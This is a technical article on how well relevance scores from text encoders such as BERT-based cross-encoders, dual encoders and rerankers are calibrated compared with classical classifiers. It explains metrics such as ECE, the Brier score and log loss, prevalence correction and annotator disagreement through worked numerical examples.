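# Calibration and uncertainty of text encoders used for relevance scoring, compared with classical classifiers

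## Relevance scores and the models that produce them

A relevance score is a number that a program assigns to a text, or to a query and a text together, to express how well the text meets a need. Search engines sort their results by these scores. Lawyers and medical reviewers who screen large document collections read the texts that score above a chosen value and set the rest aside. Chatbots that answer from retrieved documents also depend on relevance scores. The language model behind such a chatbot receives only the few passages that the search ranks highest (Gruber, 2026, *Decision Models as Rerankers*).

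Many of these scores lie between 0 and 1. For some models, a score of 0.9 is intended to mean a 90% chance that the text is relevant, but for others that reading has no basis. Which reading applies depends largely on the type of model. Classical classifiers work from word counts. Text encoders are neural networks that convert a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Most are pretrained, meaning they learn general patterns of language from a very large body of text before anyone trains them to judge relevance. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google released in 2018.

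### One query, three passages

*Pretrained Cross-Encoders*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source library Sentence Transformers, illustrates scoring with the query "How many people live in Berlin?" One passage begins "Berlin had a population of 3,520,031 registered inhabitants", and another reads "Berlin is well known for its museums." Hugging Face, which hosts such models, pairs the same query with "New York City is famous for the Metropolitan Museum of Art." A person can immediately see that only the population passage helps answer the query.

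The traditional score is TF-IDF. In the version given in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a word's weight in a text is the product of its term frequency, 1 + log₁₀(count), and its inverse document frequency, log₁₀(N/df), where N is the number of documents and df the number that contain the word. Each text becomes a vector of these weights, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the query vector and the passage vector. The only query word in the three quoted passages is "Berlin", which occurs in two of them. If these passages are the whole collection, its inverse document frequency is log₁₀(3/2), or 0.18. The cosine is 0.15 for the population passage, 0.18 for the museum passage and 0 for the New York passage. The museum passage scores highest because it has fewer rare words besides "Berlin" and because the method doesn't connect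 "people live" with "inhabitants". BM25, a refinement that many search engines still use to find candidates, adjusts for document length and repeated words, but it too matches only the words of the query.

Logistic regression turns features like this cosine into a probability. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds the products and an intercept to get z, the logit, or log of the odds. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then maps z to a probability between 0 and 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, work through a film review with six features, including the counts of positive and negative words. In their example, z is 0.833 and the probability of a positive review is 0.70. If training had produced a weight of 10 for the TF-IDF cosine and an intercept of −2, the probabilities for the Berlin passages would be 0.37, 0.44 and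 0.12. A real classifier would have more features, often one for every word in the vocabulary.

A dual encoder replaces the word counts with learned vectors. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) uses one BERT network for questions and another for passages. Each network returns a vector of 768 numbers, and the score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of their position-by-position products. For vectors of length 1, this equals the cosine. Neither network needs the other's input, so the system can encode 21 million Wikipedia passages in advance and only the question when it arrives. The models in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) work the same way, with a large language model in place of BERT. For a toy example in two dimensions, let the query be (0.8, 0.6), the population passage (0.6, 0.8),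 the museum passage (1, 0) and the New York passage (0, 1). The passages' cosines with the query are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60, respectively.

A cross-encoder processes the query and passage together, so every word of one can affect how the network represents every word of the other. Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, fed BERT the query as one sentence and the passage as a second, then passed the vector at a special position named [CLS] through one more layer to obtain "the probability of the passage being relevant". *CoRT* (2020) writes the same design as σ(W′φ(q,p) + b′), where φ(q,p) is that vector. This is again logistic regression, with features that the network computes from the pair. If the logits for the Berlin passages were 4, −3 and −6, the scores would be 0.98, 0.05 and 0.002. Cross-encoders are slow because, as Sentence Transformers notes, they need a computation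 for each pair rather than each text, so engineers mostly use them to re-sort the top results of a faster model.

| Passage | TF-IDF cosine | Logistic regression | Dual encoder | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population of Berlin | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Museums of Berlin | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Museum in New York | 0 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.002 |

The TF-IDF column is calculated from the texts alone. The other three columns use invented parameters to show the arithmetic, so they don't indicate how good any real model is.

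Many current rerankers are language models that answer "yes" or "no" to a question about relevance. *BTZSC* (2026), a text classification benchmark, gives the formula for turning the Qwen3 reranker's logits for the two words into a score, e^yes/(e^yes + e^no), which is the sigmoid of their difference. Decision models, on the market since September 2026, return a probability for each permitted answer as their normal output.

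Designers intend the outputs of logistic regression to be probabilities, as they do those of a cross-encoder trained to minimise log loss on yes-or-no labels, because that loss is lowest, on average, when the output equals the true probability. The two cosine scores are not meant as probabilities, since TF-IDF uses no relevance labels, and Karpukhin and colleagues trained their encoders to place relevant pairs closer together than irrelevant ones, which does not require 80% of the pairs at cosine 0.80 to be relevant.

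The range of a score does not show whether it is a probability of relevance. Sentence Transformers by default applies a sigmoid to any cross-encoder with one output, which puts its scores between 0 and 1. But the library also supports ranking losses such as ListNet and RankNet, which depend only on the differences between passages' scores, so adding 2 to every logit raises every sigmoid output without changing the loss. Conversely, *Querit-Reranker* (2026) computes the probabilities of high and low relevance but returns their expectation on a scale from −1 to 1, so a 0.7 probability of high relevance appears as a score of 0.4.

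### The event behind the number

The relevance event is the yes-or-no fact whose probability is being estimated. It needs to be stated because "relevant" can mean several things. The museum passage is relevant if the event is "this passage is about Berlin" but not if it is "this passage gives the number of inhabitants". Assessors often give grades instead of yes-or-no answers. *Exploiting Sentence-Level Representations for Passage Ranking* (2021) describes a collection in which crowd workers gave each pair one of four labels. Someone then has to choose the lowest grade that counts as relevant, and each choice yields a different probability for the same pair.

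The wording of the question matters as much. Tatar and Şener (2026), in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, asked two decision models whether a document contains information relevant to assessing a scientific claim, so a document that refutes the claim counts as relevant. Gruber asked decision models whether a given passage is relevant and, separately, which of up to 100 passages is the most relevant. For the second question, the probabilities add up to 1 across the passages. If three passages answer a query equally well, each can have a probability of 0.95 of being relevant but at most one third of being the most relevant.

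### Calibration and discrimination

A scorer is calibrated for an event if its stated probabilities match how often the event occurs. In search, for example, 30% of the documents to which a model assigns a 30% chance of relevance should be relevant (Penha and Hauff, 2021, *On the Calibration and Uncertainty of Neural Learning to Rank Models*). Formally, P(relevant | score = p) = p for every value p that the scorer returns. Discrimination, a separate property, is how well the scores separate relevant from non-relevant items, regardless of the scores' scale. It is usually measured by AUC, the chance that a random relevant item scores above a random non-relevant one, with ties counting half.

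If 40 of 100 pairs are relevant, a scorer that returns 0.40 for every pair is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and it is useless for search. A second scorer returns 0.95 for each relevant pair and 0.90 for each non-relevant one. Its AUC is 1, the best possible, but it is poorly calibrated because none of the 60 pairs scored 0.90 is relevant. The logistic regression in the table could resemble the first scorer, though less extremely. Its score of 0.44 for the museum passage is calibrated if 44% of all pairs with a TF-IDF cosine of 0.18 are relevant, even though it ranks that passage above the right answer.

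### The probability ranking principle

The probability ranking principle is the classic argument for using probabilities in search engines. Van Rijsbergen (1979) gives the standard wording in *Probabilistic Retrieval*: if a system sorts documents by decreasing probability of relevance to the user, estimated as accurately as the available data permit, the result will be the best obtainable from those data. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions. The main problem he identified is that it treats each document independently of the rest. For example, a second passage with Berlin's population is as relevant as the first, but a user who has just read the first gains nothing from it.

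Gordon and Lenk (1991), in *A utility theoretic examination of the probability ranking principle in information retrieval*, proved that the principle of picking the documents with the highest probabilities of relevance maximises the user's expected utility under three conditions: the probabilities are well calibrated, the system reports them with certainty, and the user judges the relevance of each retrieved document independently. Gordon and Lenk (1992), in *When is the probability ranking principle suboptimal?*, showed that the principle can be suboptimal when any one of these conditions fails.

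A model can rank documents well without being calibrated, because a ranking uses only the order of the scores, and any strictly increasing function preserves that order. *Yuanbao-Reranker* (2026) relies on this when it uses the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits as its score. Applying a sigmoid would change the scores but not the ranking. Similarly, a model that overstates all its probabilities in the same way ranks as well as a calibrated one. Miscalibration harms a ranking when it differs between documents, for example if a model inflates its scores only for long passages. This argument applies to one query at a time, as does the probability ranking principle, according to van Rijsbergen. Comparing scores across queries requires them to share a scale.

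When retrieval costs determine where to stop, the values of the probabilities matter as well as their order. *The PRP with retrieval costs* (2008), a textbook page, defines a cost C₀ for retrieving a non-relevant document and a cost C₁ for missing a relevant one. The next document retrieved is the one with the lowest value of C₀(1 − p) − C₁p. If the costs are the same for all documents, this still sorts them by p, but retrieving a document is worthwhile only while p exceeds C₀/(C₀ + C₁). If missing a relevant document costs nine times as much as retrieving a non-relevant one, the threshold is 0.1, and a model that outputs 0.05 when the true probability is 0.15 leads the reviewer to discard documents worth reading. Stopping rules based on how many relevant documents remain also depend on accurate probabilities, because the expected number is the sum of the probabilities of the unread documents.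 For 2,000 unread documents, an average probability of 0.002 gives an expected four relevant documents, while an average of 0.02 gives forty.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A score of 0.5 can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a passage says only that Berlin has more inhabitants than Hamburg. Ten assessors might split five to five on whether this answers the query, and no better model could remove the disagreement. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the text, the query or the labels. If a passage is instead written in a technical register that is rare in the training data, five copies of the model trained from different random starting points might return 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.5. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from too little evidence about this kind of text, and more labelled examples would reduce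 it. Besides aleatoric uncertainty, Penha and Hauff distinguish two epistemic sources, parameter uncertainty (different sets of weights explain the training data equally well) and structural uncertainty (which architecture to use).

The five copies' scores for the unfamiliar passage average 0.5, which is also the right score for the ambiguous one. An ordinary ranker returns only a point estimate, one number per pair, so its output cannot distinguish the two cases. Calibration does not distinguish them either, since half of the passages of each kind may well be relevant. The distinction matters because the ambiguous passage needs a clearer definition of relevance, while the unfamiliar one needs labelled data or a human reader.

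### A probability belongs to a pool

A calibrated score is valid only for the pool of items it was calibrated on, because it depends on prevalence, the share of relevant items in that pool. Prevalence varies widely. Nogueira and Cho's development data had an average of one relevant passage among 1,000 candidates per query. Tatar and Şener's 300 queries have 339 known relevant documents. These make up 1.1% of query-document pairs when each query has a pool of 100 documents, but 0.02% when each query is paired with all 5,183 documents in the collection. Training sets, however, are often deliberately balanced. Penha and Hauff, for example, trained their BERT ranker on equal numbers of relevant and non-relevant pairs.

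Bayes' theorem gives the correction. Write x for what the model knows about an item and R for relevance. Then

P(R | x) / P(not R | x) = [P(x | R) / P(x | not R)] × [P(R) / P(not R)].

On the left are the odds of relevance after looking at the item, and the last factor is the prior odds, which follow from prevalence alone. Assume that relevant items look the same in the old pool and the new one, that non-relevant items do too, and that only the mixture differs. The middle factor is then identical in both pools. Dividing one equation by the other removes it and leaves

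new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

A score of 0.9 that is correct on a balanced sample corresponds to odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9, with prior odds of 1. In a pool where 1% of items are relevant, the prior odds are 0.01/0.99 = 1/99, so the new odds are 9/99 = 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12, or about 0.083. Counting gives the same result. If 9% of relevant items and 1% of non-relevant items receive this score, then among 10,000 items, 100 of them relevant, 9 relevant and 99 non-relevant items receive it, and 9/108 ≈ 0.083. On the logit scale, the correction subtracts the same constant, ln 99 ≈ 4.6, from every score, so it changes the probabilities but not the ranking or the AUC.

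The assumption about the mixture needs checking each time. It holds for Tatar and Şener's small pools, because they sampled the other documents at random from the collection. A correct score of 0.9 in those pools would correspond to about 0.15 in the full collection. The assumption fails when a search engine has picked the candidates, because the non-relevant passages that BM25 retrieves resemble the relevant ones far more than random passages do, so the middle factor changes too.

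The new prevalence is seldom known either, so someone has to estimate it by labelling a random sample. If 3 of 300 sampled items are relevant, the estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Over that interval, the corrected value of that 0.9 ranges from about 0.02 to 0.21.

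## Measuring whether relevance scores are calibrated

To check a scorer's calibration, an evaluator compares its predicted probabilities with human judgments. The evaluator first defines the relevance event in full, for example "an assessor gives this passage grade 2 or higher for this query", and then chooses judged query-passage pairs from queries that were not used to train or recalibrate the model. Splitting the data by pair is not enough, because training on ten judged passages for a query gives the model information about that query's other passages. The share of relevant pairs should also match that of the pool the scorer will be used on.

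A reliability diagram shows where scores and judgments disagree. The evaluator sorts the pairs into bins by score, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width, and plots each bin's share of relevant pairs against its mean score. Points on the diagonal indicate agreement, and points below it indicate scores that are too high. The diagram should also show the number of pairs in each bin, since a point based on five pairs otherwise looks the same as one based on five thousand. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) avoid choosing bins by hand by fitting an isotonic regression, the best-fitting non-decreasing step function, and using its steps as the bins.

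### ECE, the Brier score and log loss

Three numbers usually accompany the diagram. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of pairs:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |r_b − p̄_b|

Here n is the number of pairs, n_b is the number in bin b, p̄_b is their mean score, and r_b is the fraction that are relevant.

The Brier score and log loss need no bins. With p_i for the score of pair i, and y_i equal to 1 if the pair is relevant and 0 if not, they are

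Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

log loss = −(1/n) Σ_i [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

The Brier score and log loss are both "strictly proper", meaning that each is lowest, on average, only when the stated probability is the true one. They differ most in how they treat extreme errors. A score of 0 for a relevant pair adds 1 to the sum of squared errors but makes the log loss infinite. In a comparison of solar flare forecasts by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast has a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193), but its log loss is infinite, while Dublin's is 0.587.

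The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and a split that goes back to Murphy's work in 1973 separates the two. With r̄ for the prevalence,

Brier score = Σ_b (n_b/n)(p̄_b − r_b)² − Σ_b (n_b/n)(r_b − r̄)² + r̄(1 − r̄)

The first term, reliability, is the squared calibration error, so lower is better. The second, resolution, increases as the bins differ more in their share of relevant pairs. The third, uncertainty, depends only on prevalence. The equation is exact if all pairs in a bin have the same score. Dimitriadis and colleagues compute a similar split, which also works for log loss, from their isotonic fit.

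### Two models and 1,000 pairs

Suppose 50 of 1,000 judged pairs are relevant. Model A gives every pair a score of 0.05. Model B gives 0.9 to 60 pairs, 30 of them relevant, and 0.02 to the other 940, 20 of them relevant. The table's last column shows Model B after a correction that replaces its two scores with the observed frequencies, 0.5 and 0.021.

| | Model A | Model B | Model B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
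| ECE | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.0442 | 0.0346 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0096 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0129 | 0.0129 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Log loss | 0.199 | 0.169 | 0.138 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Model A has a perfect ECE, although it can't tell any pair from another. Model B's ECE is only 0.025, even though its scores in one bin are 40 percentage points too high. Of the 60 pairs scored 0.9, 54 should be relevant, but only 30 are. This error adds just 0.024 to the ECE because the bin holds 6% of the pairs. The scores for the other 94% are almost exactly right.

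Model B has a slightly better Brier score and log loss than Model A. If it had given the same 60 pairs a score of 0.99 instead of 0.9, its Brier score would be 0.0490 and its log loss 0.235, both worse than Model A's, although its ranking of the pairs would not change.

A scorer with a low ECE can still make many wrong decisions. In *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026), temperature scaling reduces the ECE of relevance decisions on US shopping searches from 0.183 to 0.013, while accuracy stays at 57%.

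### Intervals from queries

These numbers come from a sample, so they need intervals. Passages for the same query are not independent, because a model that represents a query poorly tends to score many of its passages wrongly. If the 60 pairs in Model B's upper bin were independent, the 95% interval for their share of relevant pairs would be about 37% to 63%. If they instead came from 12 queries with five pairs each, and outcomes within a query had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, and the interval would widen to about 31% to 69%. A score of 0.9 is too high in either case, but a score of 0.65 would be too high only if the pairs were independent.

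Resampling queries gives such intervals without requiring an estimate of the correlation. The evaluator draws as many queries as the test set holds, with replacement, keeps all the pairs of each drawn query, and recomputes the statistic. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two models, the evaluator scores both on the same drawn queries and computes the difference. The method suits bin frequencies and Brier scores better than ECE. Resampling adds noise to every bin, and noise in either direction counts as error in ECE, so its intervals tend to be too high.

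### Different errors under the name ECE

The formula above compares the probability of relevance with the frequency of relevance, and Penha and Hauff use this version for BERT rankers. Many papers on classifiers instead report a version that compares accuracy with confidence, which is the probability of the class that the model predicts. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that researchers first defined ECE on the probability of one class and later changed it to the confidence version to handle several classes. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls the two versions binary-ECE and confidence-ECE and shows that they can differ even when there are only two classes.

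Confidence-ECE can completely miss a calibration error in relevance scores. Suppose a scorer gives 0.3 to 100 pairs, of which 40 are relevant, and 0.7 to another 100, of which 80 are relevant. Every score is 10 percentage points too low, so the ECE on the probability of relevance is 0.10. The scorer predicts "not relevant" for the first group and "relevant" for the second, both with confidence 0.7, and is right 60% and 80% of the time. Both groups fall into one bin, where the average accuracy of 70% matches the confidence, so the confidence-ECE is 0. A scorer with the wrong prevalence produces errors of this kind because all its probabilities are off in the same direction. For Model B, both versions of ECE happen to be 0.025.

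Ranking papers use a third version, based on pairs of documents. *Not All Relevance Scores are Equal* (2021) argues that ordinary ECE suits neural rankers badly because their scores don't share a scale across queries. It proposes comparing the predicted probability that one document is more relevant than another for the same query with how often it actually is. *DecisionRank* (2026) reports such a pairwise ECE for rerankers. If the predicted preference depends only on the difference between two logits, adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the pairwise ECE, just as it doesn't change a ranking loss. A low pairwise ECE is therefore a reason to trust the order and the margins, but not the probability that any one document is relevant.

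*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes three ways to summarize the gaps: the usual ECE averages their absolute values, a second version takes the root of the mean squared gap, and the maximum calibration error keeps only the largest gap. For Model B these are 0.025, 0.098 and 0.40, so a reported calibration error is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the formula.

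### Bins, small samples and easy negatives

ECE depends on how many bins the evaluator chooses. Bihani and Rayz (2023) fine-tuned BERT on three text collections and compared the ECE for two to seven bins with the ECE for eight to fifteen. After training on 10,000 texts, the average difference was 57% of the ECE for newsgroup posts, 85% for film reviews and 98% for news articles. It was 15% for a news model trained on only 100 texts, which was much worse calibrated. The number of bins therefore changes the ECE proportionally more when a model is already well calibrated. Bihani and Rayz propose fuzzy bins, in which a score near the edge between two bins counts partly towards both. Their measure changes less with the number of bins, but for the news model trained on 10,000 texts it gives an error more than eight times the ECE. The true calibration error is unknown, so nobody can tell which figure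 is closer to it.

Wide bins can hide errors, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low cancel within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. Narrow bins can make calibration look worse than it is. With few pairs in each bin, the share of relevant pairs differs from the mean score by chance, and ECE includes this difference as miscalibration. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) calculates this bias for a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K bins and n examples, the expected squared error is close to K/(6n). For 15 bins and 1,000 examples this is 0.0025, and its square root is equivalent to a gap of 5 percentage points. With 100 examples, the gap is 16 points.

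An evaluator can estimate this bias by randomly labeling each pair as relevant with probability equal to the model's score, computing the ECE, and repeating this many times with the scores fixed. The simulated ECE for Model B is about 0.005, so noise alone does not explain its observed ECE of 0.025, at least if the pairs are roughly independent.

Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that no estimator of the squared ECE is accurate for all possible distributions. If a scorer's range includes values around 0.5, every estimator has some distribution for which the estimator's expected value is wrong by at least 0.125, however large the sample. In these difficult distributions, the frequency of relevance jumps up and down between neighbouring scores. Estimates are more trustworthy when it changes gradually, which Chatterjee and Barber consider typical of ordinary classifiers.

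In search, the larger problem is usually the number of easy negatives. If an evaluator adds 9,000 random passages to the example, all irrelevant and scored 0 by Model B, its ECE falls from 0.025 to 0.0025 and its Brier score from 0.044 to 0.0044, but the scores for the 60 pairs that a user would read are still off by 40 points. *Explain then Rank* (2024) points out that scores near the most frequent label produce low errors but have no practical use, and it computes ECE for each relevance class and averages the results with equal weight. A measure of this kind, computed within each true label, gives 0.50 for Model A and 0.25 for Model B. It favours Model B, the more useful scorer, but it no longer measures calibration alone, since Model A is perfectly calibrated. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting the error separately for the scores that lead to action, such as those above the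 reading threshold.

### Misreadings of the Brier score

*On Misconceptions about the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists five common misreadings of the score, including the belief that a perfect model scores 0. In simulations with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, predictions equal to those probabilities have a median Brier score of 0.167, because outcomes can be uncertain even when their probabilities are known, as with a fair coin. A score of exactly 0 requires every prediction to be 0 or 1 and correct, which Hoessly treats as a possible sign of overfitting or a mistake.

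Brier scores are also not comparable across datasets, because they depend on the true risks as well as the predictions. In one of Hoessly's medical settings, predictions that are all 10 points too high score 0.064, while in another, predictions that exactly match the true risks score 0.168. Similarly, in a relevance pool with prevalence r̄, predicting r̄ for every pair gives a Brier score of r̄(1 − r̄), which is 0.25 when half the pairs are relevant but 0.0475 when 5% are. Reports can correct for this by giving 1 − Brier/[r̄(1 − r̄)], the proportional improvement over that constant prediction. It is 0 for Model A, 0.07 for Model B and 0.27 for the corrected Model B.

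A low Brier score does not imply good calibration either, since Model B is poorly calibrated but still beats Model A. A score near r̄(1 − r̄) does not mean that a model is useless, because even predictions that exactly match the true risks score close to this value when those risks are all similar. A score above it does not prove that the predictions are unreasonable, because reasonable predictions can exceed it by chance in a small sample.

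### Recent alternatives

Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE measures calibration without bins. It sorts the examples by score, multiplies each example's residual (label y minus score p) by the residual of the next example, and averages the products. If the scores are calibrated, neighbouring residuals are unrelated and the products average out to zero. If the scores in some region are too high, neighbouring residuals there tend to both be negative, which makes their products positive. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared ECE.

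In tests on four pretrained BERT-family sentiment classifiers, with samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews, the estimator came closer to the reference value than binned estimates did for all four models. Ten bins worked well for two models but not the other two, and one bin per 20 examples gave estimates that stayed too high. The reference was itself a bias-corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews, so the comparison is less independent than one against a known true value. The estimator also gives a squared error, which is harder to explain than an average gap, and its basic formula assumes that no two scores are equal. The accompanying test for perfect calibration treats examples as independent, so having several passages per query could cause false alarms.

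*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error using the fact that it equals the improvement the best possible recalibration would bring. The method fits a recalibration function on four fifths of the test data, measures the improvement on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. Because the fitted function cannot do better than the best possible one, the estimate does not exceed the true error on average. The method also shows how much of the error is overconfidence and how much is underconfidence.

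Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators of calibration error for two-class problems. They took the scores of 176 real classifiers and generated labels from known probabilities, so the true error was known. Most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same data overestimated the average absolute calibration error in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. The default version of V-ECE recovered a median of 84% of the true absolute error but only 37% of the squared error, and it takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 predictions on a laptop. For absolute error, it was statistically tied with plain ECE on 15 bins with equal numbers of examples, and the simpler estimators were better at ranking models by that error. These results make equal-count bins a reasonable default, but they may not carry over to a badly miscalibrated reranker, because the data were tabular and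 most of the classifiers were already well calibrated.

A third proposal focuses on confident mistakes. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proves that, for N predictions, ECE can stay below 1/N while the risk from overconfidence grows without limit. The paper's Calibrated Size Ratio sums 1/(1 − confidence) over all wrong predictions and divides by N. The ratio's expected value is 1 for a calibrated model, and higher values indicate overconfidence. The ratio fails if any confidence equals 1.

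For Model B the ratio is 1.3, which is only 1.4 standard deviations above 1. The 940 pairs with a confidence of 0.98 in "not relevant" supply nearly all of the variance and mask the error in the upper bin. For the 60 pairs scored 0.9 alone, the ratio is 5, about ten standard deviations above 1. Even with a measure designed to find dangerous overconfidence, an evaluator can therefore miss it in a pool of mostly negatives unless they examine the high scores separately.

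### Cut-offs and unjudged documents

All these measures take the labels as given. Suppose assessors graded Model B's 60 top pairs from 0 to 3, with 10 pairs at grade 3, 20 at grade 2, 24 at grade 1 and 6 at grade 0. If only grades 2 and 3 count as relevant, 30 pairs are relevant and the score of 0.9 is 40 percentage points too high, but if grade 1 also counts, 54 are relevant and the score is correct. A model trained with one cut-off and tested with another will therefore look miscalibrated even if its scores are perfectly calibrated for the cut-off used in training.

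Missing judgments can also make scores look too high. In large collections, assessors usually read only the documents that earlier systems ranked highly, and evaluation software often counts the rest as non-relevant. Suppose that 20 of the 60 pairs in the 0.9 bin are unjudged and that 30 of the 40 judged pairs are relevant. Counting the unjudged pairs as non-relevant gives 50%. Leaving them out gives 75%, but the judged pairs are not a random sample. The true share lies between 30/60 and 50/60, or 50% and 83%. Even the upper end is below 0.9, so the scores in this bin are too high however the missing pairs would be judged. When the range is too wide to decide, an assessor can judge a random sample of the missing pairs. If 4 of 10 sampled pairs are relevant, about 8 of the 20 missing pairs should be, and the estimate is (30 + 8)/60, or 63%. The problem is likely to be worse for a new encoder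 than for BM25, because an encoder finds relevant passages that share few words with the query, and earlier systems may never have shown those passages to an assessor.

### When assessors disagree

Assessors may also disagree about the same passage. If 60% of all potential assessors would call it relevant, the probability of a relevant label is 0.60 from one randomly chosen assessor, 0.68 from a majority vote of five, and about 0.98 from a majority vote of 101. A score of 0.95 is far too high for the single assessor's label and slightly too low for the majority label of 101 assessors.

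Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, measured how well a model's confidence fits individual opinions after it is calibrated to majority votes. One of their datasets, ChaosNLI, has 100 human judgments for each pair of sentences on whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. This is not a relevance task, but the model reads two texts together, as a cross-encoder does. For the encoder RoBERTa-Large, the confidence-ECE against a random annotator's label was 27.8% before correction. Temperature scaling on majority votes reduced it to 10.6%, and temperature scaling on the full distribution of votes reduced it to 3.2%. More flexible corrections fitted to majority votes did no better than 10.6%, so the remaining error came from the labels, not the correction method.

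One randomly chosen vote per item worked as well as all 100, with an error of 2.8%. The noise in single votes averages out over many items, whereas a majority vote removes the disagreement. Relevance collections with one assessor per pair may therefore already suit calibration to individual opinion, provided that the assessors resemble the eventual users. Where several people judged each pair, their separate votes are worth keeping.

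Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found an effect in the same direction for three BERT-type models on two parts of ChaosNLI and for three image models. In all nine cases, a temperature fitted to single labels gave a worse Brier score against the human distribution than one fitted to the distribution itself, by 0.045 to 0.134 for text and at most 0.003 for images. But Dogah also fitted the two temperatures on different items, the first on a separate validation set and the second on half of the ambiguous test items. On one part of ChaosNLI, the second temperature reduced DistilBERT's ECE even against single labels, from 0.241 to 0.041, which suggests that the first was a poor fit for those items regardless of label type. Tao and colleagues fitted both kinds of correction on the same items, so their comparison isolates the effect of the labels better.

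Ordinary temperature scaling still helps. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of rating the severity of cyberbullying, found that temperature scaling closed half the gap between the model's predictions and the distribution of annotators' ratings, without using that distribution. A small correction fitted to the annotators' distribution closed most of the remaining gap.

Some researchers doubt that calibration error is meaningful when people disagree about the label. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, endorse an earlier argument that ECE presupposes one valid label per item. Tao and colleagues reply that the error against a random annotator's label remains meaningful, because a user who receives one person's judgment experiences that error. This reply is convincing for relevance scores as long as the event being predicted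 is defined to specify whose judgment counts.

The paper by Mickus and colleagues measures whether models are uncertain about the same items that people disagree on. It does not measure calibration error, so despite its title, it cannot show that claims of overconfidence are false. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when probabilities or votes are spread more evenly across the labels. Across 24 small BERT models, the rank correlation between the models' average entropy and the annotators' entropy was 0.39 on one part of ChaosNLI and −0.01 on the other. For five language models with about a billion parameters each, it was 0.28 and 0.13. Training on the distribution of votes raised this correlation on a sentiment dataset, but only from 0.12 to 0.20 for the larger models. A score near 0.5 is thus weak evidence that assessors would disagree about a passage, even when scores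 near 0.5 are correct on average.

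## How well classical text classifiers are calibrated

Logistic regression, naive Bayes, support vector machines and tree ensembles can rank the same passages about equally well yet give them very different scores. The scores differ mostly because the models have different training objectives and make different assumptions about words. Logistic regression is usually the best calibrated of the four, but only under conditions that text data often don't meet.

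### Logistic regression

Training a logistic regression means finding the weights with the lowest total log loss on the labelled texts. For a text with label y and score p = σ(z), the derivative of the log loss with respect to p is (p − y)/[p(1 − p)], and the slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p). Their product is p − y. Because z is a weighted sum of the features, the derivative with respect to the weight of feature j is (p − y)x_j, as Jurafsky and Martin derive. At the minimum, these derivatives add up to zero over the training texts, so for every feature j

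Σ_i (y_i − p_i) x_ij = 0

The difference y_i − p_i is called the residual. The intercept acts as a feature that equals 1 for every text, so the residuals sum to zero and the mean score equals the share of relevant texts in the training data. *Probability calibration*, a guide to the programming library scikit-learn, calls this the balance property. It also holds for individual words. If a feature is 1 for texts that contain "inhabitants" and 0 for all others, the mean score of the training texts with that word equals the share of those texts that are relevant.

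The equations guarantee that scores are right on average over groups of texts, but not that each score is calibrated. Suppose the training data consist of 300 passages. The query word is absent from 100 passages, of which 10 are relevant. It occurs once in another 100 and twice in the remaining 100, and 70 passages in each of these two groups are relevant. If the word count is the only feature, the fitted scores for the three groups are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The residuals total −10, +20 and −10, so they sum to zero, both before and after multiplying by the word count (0 + 20 − 20). The mean score of 0.5 matches the overall share of relevant passages, yet each score is wrong by 10 or 20 percentage points. The model has to add the same amount to the logit for the second occurrence as for the first, while in these data only the first matters. Adding a feature for whether the word occurs at all would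 remove the error.

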